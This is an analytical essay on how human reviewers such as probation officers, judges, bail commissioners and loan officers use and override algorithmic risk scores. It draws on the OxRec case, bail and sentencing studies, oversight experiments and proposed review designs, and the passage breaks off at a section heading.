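Probation officers may depart from OxRec, and their training material tells them it only supports their judgement. But the inspectorate doubted that their involvement was always meaningful. An internal training podcast told staff that their own judgement without OxRec was no more reliable than tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who disagreed with a "low" result could check whether the score was within a point or two of "medium" and adjust their own assessment accordingly.

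The software shows officers the OxRec result just before they enter their final assessment, and they must give reasons if they depart from it. They can't see which factors contributed most to it. In 2023 and 2024 their assessment matched OxRec's in 78 percent of cases, though the inspectorate notes that this doesn't show what they would have concluded without it. A university study found that OxRec and the person's criminal record had the most influence on the officers' assessments, but concluded that OxRec was not decisive.

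The result then appears in the report to the court, and the inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention it. If the OxRec score and the officer's assessment both indicate a medium risk, a judge may treat them as two separate opinions, although the officer saw the score before assessing the risk. The inspectorate did not examine how much the faulty scores influenced the probation service's advice or how judges weighed that advice, so it is unclear whether the faulty scores changed anyone's sentence.

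The OxRec case also parallels Ewert. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service decided there was no discrimination and did not investigate, arguing that the score changes the result by only 0 to 2 percent on average. Such a small effect reduces the risk of discrimination, but it also makes using the variable at all harder to justify. Under the criteria of the Dutch human rights institute, a variable that probably stands in for race or nationality is acceptable only if, among other things, it substantially improves the tool.

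The inspectorate thought OxRec looked at first like a system the AI Act prohibits, since it uses profiling to predict crime, but concluded that the exception applied because the officer's final assessment doesn't rest solely on the profile. That argument depends on how much the officer contributes, which the inspectorate had found reason to doubt.

The probation service denies that OxRec is an AI system, because it doesn't keep learning. The inspectorate replies that the AI Act doesn't require this. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to examine where classical statistics ends and AI begins. The service also uses three tools for sex offenders, which the inspectorate does not regard as AI because people devised their scoring rules. Staff agree with these tools even more often, in 82 percent of cases, but the Act's human oversight rules wouldn't apply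 to them.

If OxRec is a high-risk AI system, the probation service has until August 2030 to meet most of the Act's requirements, because the tool was already in use. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* recommended correcting the software as soon as possible, and suspending OxRec if that took too long. The service has since paused OxRec, after consulting prosecutors, the courts and the prison service, and plans to bring it back after making all the improvements. Correcting the formulas alone would improve the scores, but officers would still see them just before making their own assessment.

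## What judges do when they are given a risk score

Judges who receive risk scores usually change only a few of their decisions, and they still often depart from the scores. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research from law, economics, psychology and other fields and concluded that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing so far. The main field studies cover older decisions, made in Virginia in the early 2000s, Kentucky after 2011, one US city from 2016 onwards, and Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019.

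A score can change judges' decisions without improving them, and a judge's overrides may be poor even if they are rare. Either the score or the overrides may also help one group of defendants and harm another. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, but people often cite these studies to show that human oversight works or that it doesn't.

### Kentucky's bail reform

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and recommended release for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate among these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, from 63 to 100 percent. It rose by four points, to 67 percent, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). This figure compares the periods before and after the reform,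 so other changes may explain part of the rise.

Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* cites Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, who says that judges often disregard the tool. They may do so because they know something the score leaves out. The Intercept (2020) describes a 29-year-old man whom police arrested for burglary in Hardin County after what he called a domestic dispute at his own house. The authorities thought he might flee because he came from Louisville, about an hour away. Kentucky had used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) since 2013, and none of its nine factors concerns an address, so this worry probably came from outside the score. Coming from Louisville was also rather weak evidence that he would flee, since he lived in the house where police arrested him.

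### A recommendation without new information

The economist Alex Albright found a way to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains that from then on they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. A researcher can therefore compare how bail decisions changed on either side of the cut-off.

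In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), which covers bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. For example, suppose judges set lenient bail for 40 of every 100 defendants on both sides of a risk-score cut-off. A reform then introduces a recommendation of lenient bail for defendants below the cut-off, and the number rises to 54 below it but stays at 40 above it. The judges had the same predictions before and after the reform, so the recommendation probably explains the extra 14.

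This result is compatible with Stevenson's smaller figure of four points, because it covers only marginal cases and measures lenient bail rather than release. Some defendants would have paid a money bail and gone home anyway.

A recommendation may matter even to a judge who already knows the score because it protects her from blame, and Albright's results are consistent with this explanation. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the state recommended releasing him. Under the earlier formula for cut-offs, a judge who regards a mistaken release as four times as bad as a needless detention should detain anyone with a risk above 20 percent. If the recommendation takes some of the blame off her, so that a mistaken release is three times as bad for her, the cut-off rises to 25 percent. She now releases a defendant with a risk of 22 percent, even though she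 thinks he is as dangerous as before.

Judges might also follow the recommendation because they see it as an instruction from the legislature. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, stresses that bail decisions changed although the predictions did not. That would be true under either explanation.

Research on elections gives the blame explanation some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges more likely followed the recommendations because a mistaken release would have hurt them more at that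 time, since their knowledge of the algorithm presumably didn't change for only those weeks.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, with explicit instructions that they should reduce the prison population. The factors in the scores included the type of offence, age, prior convictions and employment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first published as a working paper in 2019, Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less.

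The change didn't achieve the state's aims. According to an abstract for a talk by Stevenson, published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), there was no net reduction in incarceration because the longer and shorter sentences roughly offset each other. The researchers also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) write that judges systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggest they had other aims. The clearest example is age. Young people reoffend more often, so a young defendant gets a higher score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, on the grounds that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 45-year-old who did the same thing. A judge who gives the 19-year-old a short sentence may fully accept the score's estimate of his risk.

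This makes it hard to call such a departure a mistake. If the only aim is to prevent crime, the judge has ignored one of the best predictors available. But if a sentence should also reflect blame, as the Wisconsin court assumed in Loomis, the score covers only part of what the judge has to decide.

It also helps explain how judges can depart from a score and still be influenced by it. Suppose a judge would have given a young burglar 12 months without a score, and the sentence that goes with his high score is 24. The judge settles on 16. The file records a departure of eight months in his favour, although the score has added four months to his sentence. The working paper found something similar in Virginia, where some judges became harsher towards young defendants after the state introduced the scores, even though judges in general were still more lenient towards them than the scores implied.

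### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to find out whether judges' overrides are correct. A researcher can check whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a detained defendant would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select the cases in which the outcome is known. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

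An analysis that counts only released defendants can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 defendants have the highest score. The judge detains 60 who seem unstable, half of whom would have been arrested if released. The judge releases the other 40, who have jobs and families, and 4 are later arrested. If all 100 had been released, 34 percent would have been arrested, so the judge was quite good at choosing whom to release. But the arrest rate among those released is only 10 percent, which makes the score look far too pessimistic and the judge needlessly harsh.

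A study can avoid this problem by comparing only totals. The Virginia study could compare reoffending among everyone the courts sentenced without knowing what any particular prisoner would have done outside prison. That comparison is enough to judge the policy, but not to show which of the judges' departures were right.

### Overrides in one American city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied bail decisions in a US city from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The method relies on courts assigning cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants.

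Suppose Judge A releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 commit misconduct, while Judge B releases 90, of whom 20 do. If B releases everyone A would have released, B's 20 extra releases led to six extra cases of misconduct, a rate of 30 percent. This rate estimates how often those 20 people would have committed misconduct if A had released them too. It is higher than the 20 percent among the people A did release, so A seems to have some skill at telling who is risky. Nobody released the last ten defendants, so a researcher can only estimate their behaviour by extending the trend across many judges.

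To compare A with an algorithm, we also need to know how many of the 70 defendants with the lowest scores would have committed misconduct if the court had released them. If 12 would have, A's overrides led to two more cases of misconduct than following the algorithm would have, for the same number of releases.

In the city's courts, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

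This is the strongest evidence against leaving overrides to each judge's discretion. It is harder to attribute to a difference in aims than the Virginia result, because bail decisions are mostly meant to get people back to court and prevent new crimes, the same outcomes the algorithm predicts. Some overrides may still reflect other concerns, such as a defendant's small children at home.

The finding doesn't show that courts should ban overrides, because a ban would also stop the 10 percent of judges who improve on the algorithm. A court might try to identify those judges and give them more freedom. But it would need many decisions from each judge, since one with only 20 overrides can easily look good by luck.

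### The Dane County trial

Dane County tested the PSA in a randomised trial. Imai and colleagues published the first analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They knew of no earlier randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in criminal courts, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades before.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings, and nobody in the courtroom saw it in the rest. The commissioner mainly had to choose between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail. The PSA came with a recommendation. The county's grid could recommend cash bail at the time, but guidance from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research has since ruled out recommending it.

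In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared recommendations and decisions in 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of the trial. They knew the recommendation even when the commissioner did not, so their figures include how often decisions matched a recommendation the commissioner had not seen. That number is missing for VioGén and RisCanvi.

| Recommendation and decision | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
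|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA cash bail, commissioner signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the PSA was hidden and 75.5 percent when they saw it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) means that showing the PSA changed at least about six decisions in every hundred. Commissioners who saw it still departed from its recommendation in about a quarter of cases, and when it recommended cash bail, they granted a signature bond almost half the time.

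Most of the 75.5 percent agreement would have happened without the PSA. The PSA probably mattered most when the commissioner was undecided. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, so the man didn't have to pay.

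The final results on decisions were similar (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 on the scale for new arrests, 45 percent received a signature bond with the PSA, compared with 58 percent without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

### Changed decisions, unchanged outcomes

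These changes led to no measurable improvement. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Griffin and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness over two years of follow-up.

The conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes is slightly too strong. If 1,891 cases were 40 percent of the trial, the trial had about 4,700 cases, and chance alone could produce a gap in new crime of roughly two and a half percentage points in either direction. The trial makes a large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

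If Griffin and colleagues are right about bail, we should expect the PSA to have only a small effect on misconduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on whether they received, for example, a signature bond or low cash bail. In the group with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 of every 100 defendants away from a signature bond. If 5 percent of those 13 respond to bail, the change prevents less than one case of misconduct per hundred defendants. Even a perfect score couldn't have prevented much misconduct, because the bail decision so rarely affects what defendants do.

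Griffin and colleagues also suspect that the PSA didn't rank defendants well in Dane County, because people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Selective labels may account for some of this, since the comparison includes only defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the remaining high scorers would look safer than the whole group was.

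The county announced, without waiting for any of these results, that it would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Commissioners still don't have to follow the PSA, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

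### How a trial copes with missing outcomes

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the PSA made commissioners more accurate. They considered two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind in an individual case, but random assignment makes it possible to calculate how much the PSA changes the number of errors.

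Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, and *N* of them would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves because the assignment was random.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misconduct | 180 | 170 |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 570 | 560 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 270 |
| Needless cash bail | 1,000 − *N* − 570 | 1,000 − *N* − 560 |

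Showing judges the PSA prevents 10 mistaken signature bonds and causes 10 needless cash bails, so the total number of errors stays the same. We don't know that total because it depends on *N*, but *N* cancels out when we subtract one column from the other.

The calculation assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. Defence lawyers also saw the PSA, so a few defendants may have heard their score, but this seems unlikely to have made many of them skip court.

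In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions. Seeing the PSA also didn't clearly make commissioners better at choosing when to override it. The researchers describe the analysis as an illustration of their method on interim data, so it is weaker evidence than the final report, but neither showed a visible benefit from the PSA.

### Would the PSA have done better alone?

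No decision in the trial rested on the PSA alone, but the data still allow comparing its recommendations with the commissioner's decisions. Where the two agreed, they were both right or both wrong. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner granted a signature bond, the defendant's later behaviour shows which was right. The right decision is unknown only for defendants who received cash bail against the recommendation, who made up 9.4 percent of the cases without the PSA. The researchers calculated the result for the best and worst possible behaviour in this group, and used the other half of the trial to narrow the range.

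The PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail significantly more often than the commissioners did. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher. Whether the PSA is worse overall depends on how bad each type of error is. Judged by missed court dates, the commissioners were clearly preferable if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. Judged by violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data were inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

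This result may not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' own decisions. In the cases where commissioners didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail 36 percent of the time, while they imposed cash bail only 25 percent of the time. A harsher decision-maker will normally impose cash bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks defendants just as well. Part of the problem may therefore have been the county's grid, which turned scores into recommendations, and a more lenient grid might have done better.

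The researchers also assessed each outcome separately. When they looked at violent crime, they counted cash bail as needless if the defendant would only have missed court. This makes both the commissioners and the PSA look worse, but the effect is larger for the PSA because the PSA recommended cash bail more often.

They also looked for the cases in which a commissioner should follow the PSA, and found a small group with relatively high scores for missing court and new arrests, plus a flag for violence. Showing the PSA only in the best-suited cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

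Finally, they gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher and less accurate than the commissioners. The model is now old, and it had only the few facts that go into the PSA, so the result is little evidence of what a newer model could do with a full case file.

### Black and white defendants

Even if a score has little effect on average, it may affect some groups more than others. Albright examined this for the Kentucky reform in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Criminal Legal News appears to describe the same research but credits it to Stevenson. It reports that judges were more likely to reject a recommendation of release for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white defendants at moderate risk. It quotes Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for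 white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. That explanation is plausible, but bail records don't show how judges understood the word.

A statewide racial gap in release rates can also arise when every judge treats similar defendants alike. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and its judges respond to a reform by releasing an additional 20 percent of each group. Another county has 50 of each, and its judges change nothing. Across both counties, the release rate rises by about 13 percentage points for white defendants and 3 for Black defendants. A researcher has to compare similar defendants before the same judges to tell this apart from unequal overrides. Getting more judges to follow the recommendation would address the difference between counties, while unequal overrides call for checking how individual judges depart from it.

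In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. If Black defendants have higher scores on average, they will get longer sentences even from a judge who treats defendants with the same score alike. Training judges to apply the scores consistently would remove only the second disparity.

Giving the PSA to Dane County's commissioners did not significantly change the racial fairness of their decisions. But following the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail, particularly on non-white arrestees. The commissioners' departures from it probably spared some non-white defendants from paying bail, whereas overrides in Kentucky seem to have widened the racial gap. A rule that made overrides harder could therefore reduce inequality in one court and increase it in another.

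## How well reviewers catch a score's errors, and what helps

A reviewer reduces a score's errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. In several experiments people failed to do this, because they trusted bad advice, ignored good advice or followed their own prejudices. Loan officers did better in some field studies, probably because they knew things about borrowers that the score left out. Banks and courts can change how they organise reviews to get more useful overrides and fewer harmful ones, though the evidence for most of these changes is limited.

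### When review reduces errors

Suppose a bank's model decides *N* loan applications and gets *E* of them wrong. A loan officer then reviews all of them. She corrects a share *h* of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*E* × *h* > (*N* − *E*) × *f*

If the model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong and the officer catches 40 percent of these errors, she corrects 40. If she also wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 27 errors, and the bank ends up with 87 errors instead of 100. If she wrongly overturns 5 percent, she adds 45, and the bank ends up with 105.

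An officer who overrides at random fails this test, because she overturns right and wrong decisions at the same rate and there are nine times as many right ones. To pass, she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. The required ratio rises as the model gets more accurate. The table assumes that she catches 40 percent of the errors however accurate the model is.

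| Model's errors per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Review helps if she spoils less than |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 10% of right decisions |
| 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.8% |

So if a bank buys a better model, its reviews may start to do harm even though the officer works exactly as before.

When only two outcomes are possible, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, the officer is right in 40 of 67 overrides when her review helps and in 40 of 85 when it hurts. The override rates are 6.7 and 8.5 percent, and nobody could tell from these rates alone which review helped.

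The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. The lender from earlier earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €9,500 on a default. If all 67 overrides turn refusals into approvals, the 40 good ones earn it €20,000 and the 27 bad ones cost it €256,500. The review therefore reduces the number of errors by 13 but loses the lender €236,500.

Sometimes people can't agree on what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a reviewer who checks a hiring system for discrimination. The system's provider may have tested it against a statistical measure of fairness, but the reviewer has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends much more on context. If it is unclear which candidate she should have chosen, it is also unclear whether the system misled her. Experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with a known right answer, so their results are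 easier to interpret, but the tasks are less like a real hiring decision.

### Green and Chen's experiments

Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how people use algorithmic advice in simulated pretrial and loan decisions. They proposed three standards for judging the combination of person and algorithm, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises:

- Accuracy: people predict better with the algorithm than without it.
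- Reliability: people can tell how well they and the algorithm perform, and rely on it accordingly.
- Fairness: people use the algorithm without bias by race, gender or similar characteristics.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews these experiments and similar research. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. But people judged the algorithm's accuracy poorly, and when they departed from its advice, they usually made the prediction worse. They also showed racial bias in how they used the advice.

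An algorithm's advice can improve people's predictions even when their overrides make the algorithm's results worse. Suppose people predict correctly in 60 percent of cases on their own and in 65 percent with the algorithm's advice, while the algorithm alone is right in 70 percent. The advice raises people's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but their decisions are still 5 points less accurate than the algorithm's. Human review looks good in studies that report only the first comparison and bad in those that report only the second.

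Later work by Green and Chen, along with other research, found that risk scores led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. Participants in these experiments included judges, law students and laypeople. A judge who sees a risk score may, for example, think less about how detention would affect a defendant's children. Counting errors misses this effect, which even a perfectly accurate score could have.

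Participants in online experiments usually know only what is on the screen, so they have little extra information to help them correct an algorithm's errors. A judge also hears the defence, and a loan officer may have known the borrower for years. The experiments therefore give better evidence about reviewers who see the same data as the algorithm than about reviewers who know more.

### The Joint Research Centre's study

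In the summer of 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for a study (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew, so they gave 528 members of the public two tasks. In the hiring task, people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the lending task, they received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, and an investment turned this into 300 units. They could then return any amount to the lender. On average, they solved 61 sums and returned 108 units.

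Gaudeul and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the results. The "fair" one used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" one also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced accuracy from about 92 to 85 percent in the lending task. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of people.

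Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. About a third of them had no model, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either model. But even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. As a result, the groups with a model earned no more than the group without one.

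The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, despite the warning. Wisconsin requires presentence reports to list the weaknesses of COMPAS, but this result suggests that people may read such a list and still rely on the score just as much.

Low agreement with a score doesn't show that the score is harmless. The professionals often ignored the models but were still influenced by them. Those who decided alone favoured women, even though 51 percent of the whole sample said they preferred men. The fair model removed this advantage for women but did not remove bias by nationality. The generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians.

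In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, the professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. Human review let existing prejudices into the decision, but the models did not make people act on them more than they would have anyway. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, which is a slightly stronger claim than their data support.

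### Lenders with a slider

Field studies of lending are more favourable to human judgement. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies scores for lenders' monthly credit decisions. They gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider in the company's software that let them adjust the score.

*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) describes a study of trade credit, where a business lets its customers pay later. A lender in this position cares about both late payments and future orders. Late payments fell more and customers placed larger orders after lenders departed from the recommended credit line, according to Sutherland. *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation on automated car loans, describes the benefit of such departures as an incremental improvement on the machine's recommendations.

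A reviewer who sets an amount on a slider can reduce a model's error without eliminating it, which is impossible when the only choices are to approve or refuse. Suppose the model recommends a credit line of €10,000 when €14,000 would be best. A lender who raises it to €12,000 halves the error. She makes the error larger only if she lowers the credit line or raises it above €18,000.

Costello and colleagues randomly chose which half of the lenders got the slider, so a difference between the two halves is good evidence that having it matters. It is harder to tell which adjustments were useful, because the lenders chose when to use the slider and probably used it most for customers they knew well.

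*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what loan officers add to an AI model's recommendations at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. According to a presentation of the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all the decisions until 2020, a model made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have made them with the model's recommendations in front of them. The officers added more to loan profits when they used more soft information, meaning information that doesn't fit easily into a standard form.

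The researchers could find this information in the officers' written comments. *AI-assisted Lending*, a set of slides discussing the study, lists business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations for lawsuits or cash-flow problems. If an officer knows that a customer missed a payment because a large client went bankrupt, the officer has a reason to override that customer's score but not the others. Such knowledge can make a reviewer much more likely to overturn wrong decisions than right ones.

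### Why reviewers miss errors

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A loan officer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 10 percent might settle on 20 after seeing a model's estimate of 30. If the bank's cut-off is 15 percent, she refuses the loan because of the model's estimate, although she thinks she has corrected it in the applicant's favour. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the grades affected choices even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics. According to Green, training can reduce people's tendency to follow automated outputs but doesn't eliminate it.

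Errors can also be hard to recognise. Green cites research on police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system. The police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Reviewers are legally expected to understand the system, but explanations of its output don't always help them catch errors. In experiments that Green reviews, explanations sometimes led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and showing them how a model worked made them worse at finding its errors. One reason may be that a wrong result can have a sensible explanation. For example, "Refused because of a recent default" sounds convincing even if the default belongs to someone else with the same name.

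Reviewers also need time and some willingness to use it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which four groups of three experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline grades or the kinds of answers the system was likely to get wrong. The workshops recorded people's experiences and don't show which approach catches the most errors.

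According to earlier work that Faas and colleagues draw on, a good overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own actions and the right motivation. An exhausted reviewer lacks that control, and a badly paid or badly judged one may lack the motivation. *Rise of the Machines* cites evidence that loan officers have incentives to manipulate data to get applications approved. In Zhejiang, loan officers added less profit where their interests conflicted more with the company's.

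Paying reviewers for good results is not enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study earned more if they chose well, but they still missed most of the benefit of the models' advice. The sums were small, but the larger problem was probably that nobody told them whether their choices had been right. Some complained about this in interviews afterwards.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

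Asking reviewers for a provisional decision before showing them the score can reduce anchoring, and it also helps to measure the score's influence. Green cites experiments, including one he ran with Chen, in which such prompts improved the combined performance of people and algorithms. He considers the approach promising but wants further tests. In the Dutch probation service, by contrast, officers saw the OxRec result just before entering their final assessment.

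This method has drawbacks. The officer has to read every file before she knows which ones are difficult. If she also sticks to her first answer, she will correct more of the model's errors but also overturn more of its right decisions. The bank can use its records of both decisions to check which effect is larger.

The bank could also let the provisional decision stand when it agrees with the score and send the file to a second officer when it doesn't. The second officer reviews the file without knowing which answer came from the score. She then spends her time on files where at least one of the two answers is wrong.

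### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

Many institutions ask for a reason only when a reviewer departs from the score. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, must give a written justification and get a supervisor's approval to override a score. He lists this requirement among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

Requiring a written reason for each override reduces the number of overrides but doesn't necessarily improve them. The officer who corrects 40 percent of the model's errors and overturns 5 percent of its right decisions adds five errors per 1,000 files, because she corrects 40 errors and overturns 45 right decisions. If the extra paperwork halves both kinds of override, she corrects 20 errors and overturns about 22 right decisions, so her review still adds slightly more errors than it removes. The rule helps if writing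 down a reason makes her drop mostly the weak overrides. If she then corrects 35 errors and overturns 27 right decisions, her review removes eight errors overall.

Asking for a reason in every case makes agreeing as much work as disagreeing, and it gives the officer a chance to notice when she has no reason. A field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University offers some support. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The support is indirect because encouraging officers to think critically is different from requiring them to enter a reason on a form.

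Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override a score. A bank could tell its officers, for example, that savings, a new job or proof of a mistaken entry can justify an override, but that a good impression on the phone does not. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly suggest that people should base overrides on factors that only humans can judge.

### Test files with known answers

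A bank can measure how many errors its officers catch by mixing test files into their normal work. It might take an old file in which the score wrongly counted another person's default, change the personal details and see whether the officer notices the mistake. The bank chooses the right answer for each test file, so it can check the officer's decision even though it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

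Twenty such files are too few to measure one officer's detection rate precisely. If she catches 8, her observed rate is 40 percent, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. A bank learns more by combining the results of many officers.

A test of reviewers also has to include files in which the score is right, because a bank that tests only whether officers find planted errors will reward those who override every score. It needs far more of these files than files with errors. In the example at the start, the result depended on whether the officer wrongly changed 3 or 5 percent of correct decisions. In 200 test files with correct scores, that would be about 6 mistakes or 10, a difference that chance can easily produce.

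Test files can only contain errors that somebody has thought of, so they would probably not have revealed that OxRec had swapped two formulas. Officers might also work more carefully if they know that test files are in the pile. A bank could check whether they do by introducing the files in some branches before others and comparing the quality of decisions on ordinary applications.

### Audits of overrides

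Real overrides can be checked too, at least when a reviewer overrides a refusal. Suppose the lender that breaks even at a default risk of 5 percent lets an officer approve 200 applicants whom the score would have refused. Her overrides make money on average if 8 of them default, a rate of 4 percent, and lose money if 20 default, a rate of 10 percent. When the officer refuses people the score would have approved, the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random share of them anyway and accept some losses.

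Audits can also reveal bias. Green wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities, and Gaudeul and colleagues propose reviewing the decisions to override as well as the AI's recommendations. If an officer approves 12 of every 100 German applicants who score just below the cut-off but only 4 of every 100 Italians, the bank should read the files to check whether the Germans sent in more evidence or the officer prefers them.

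If the bank audits only overrides, officers learn that agreeing with the score is safe. The bank should therefore also audit a sample of files in which the officer followed the score, and tell officers what it finds. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Joint Research Centre, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

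### Fewer reviews, in better-chosen cases

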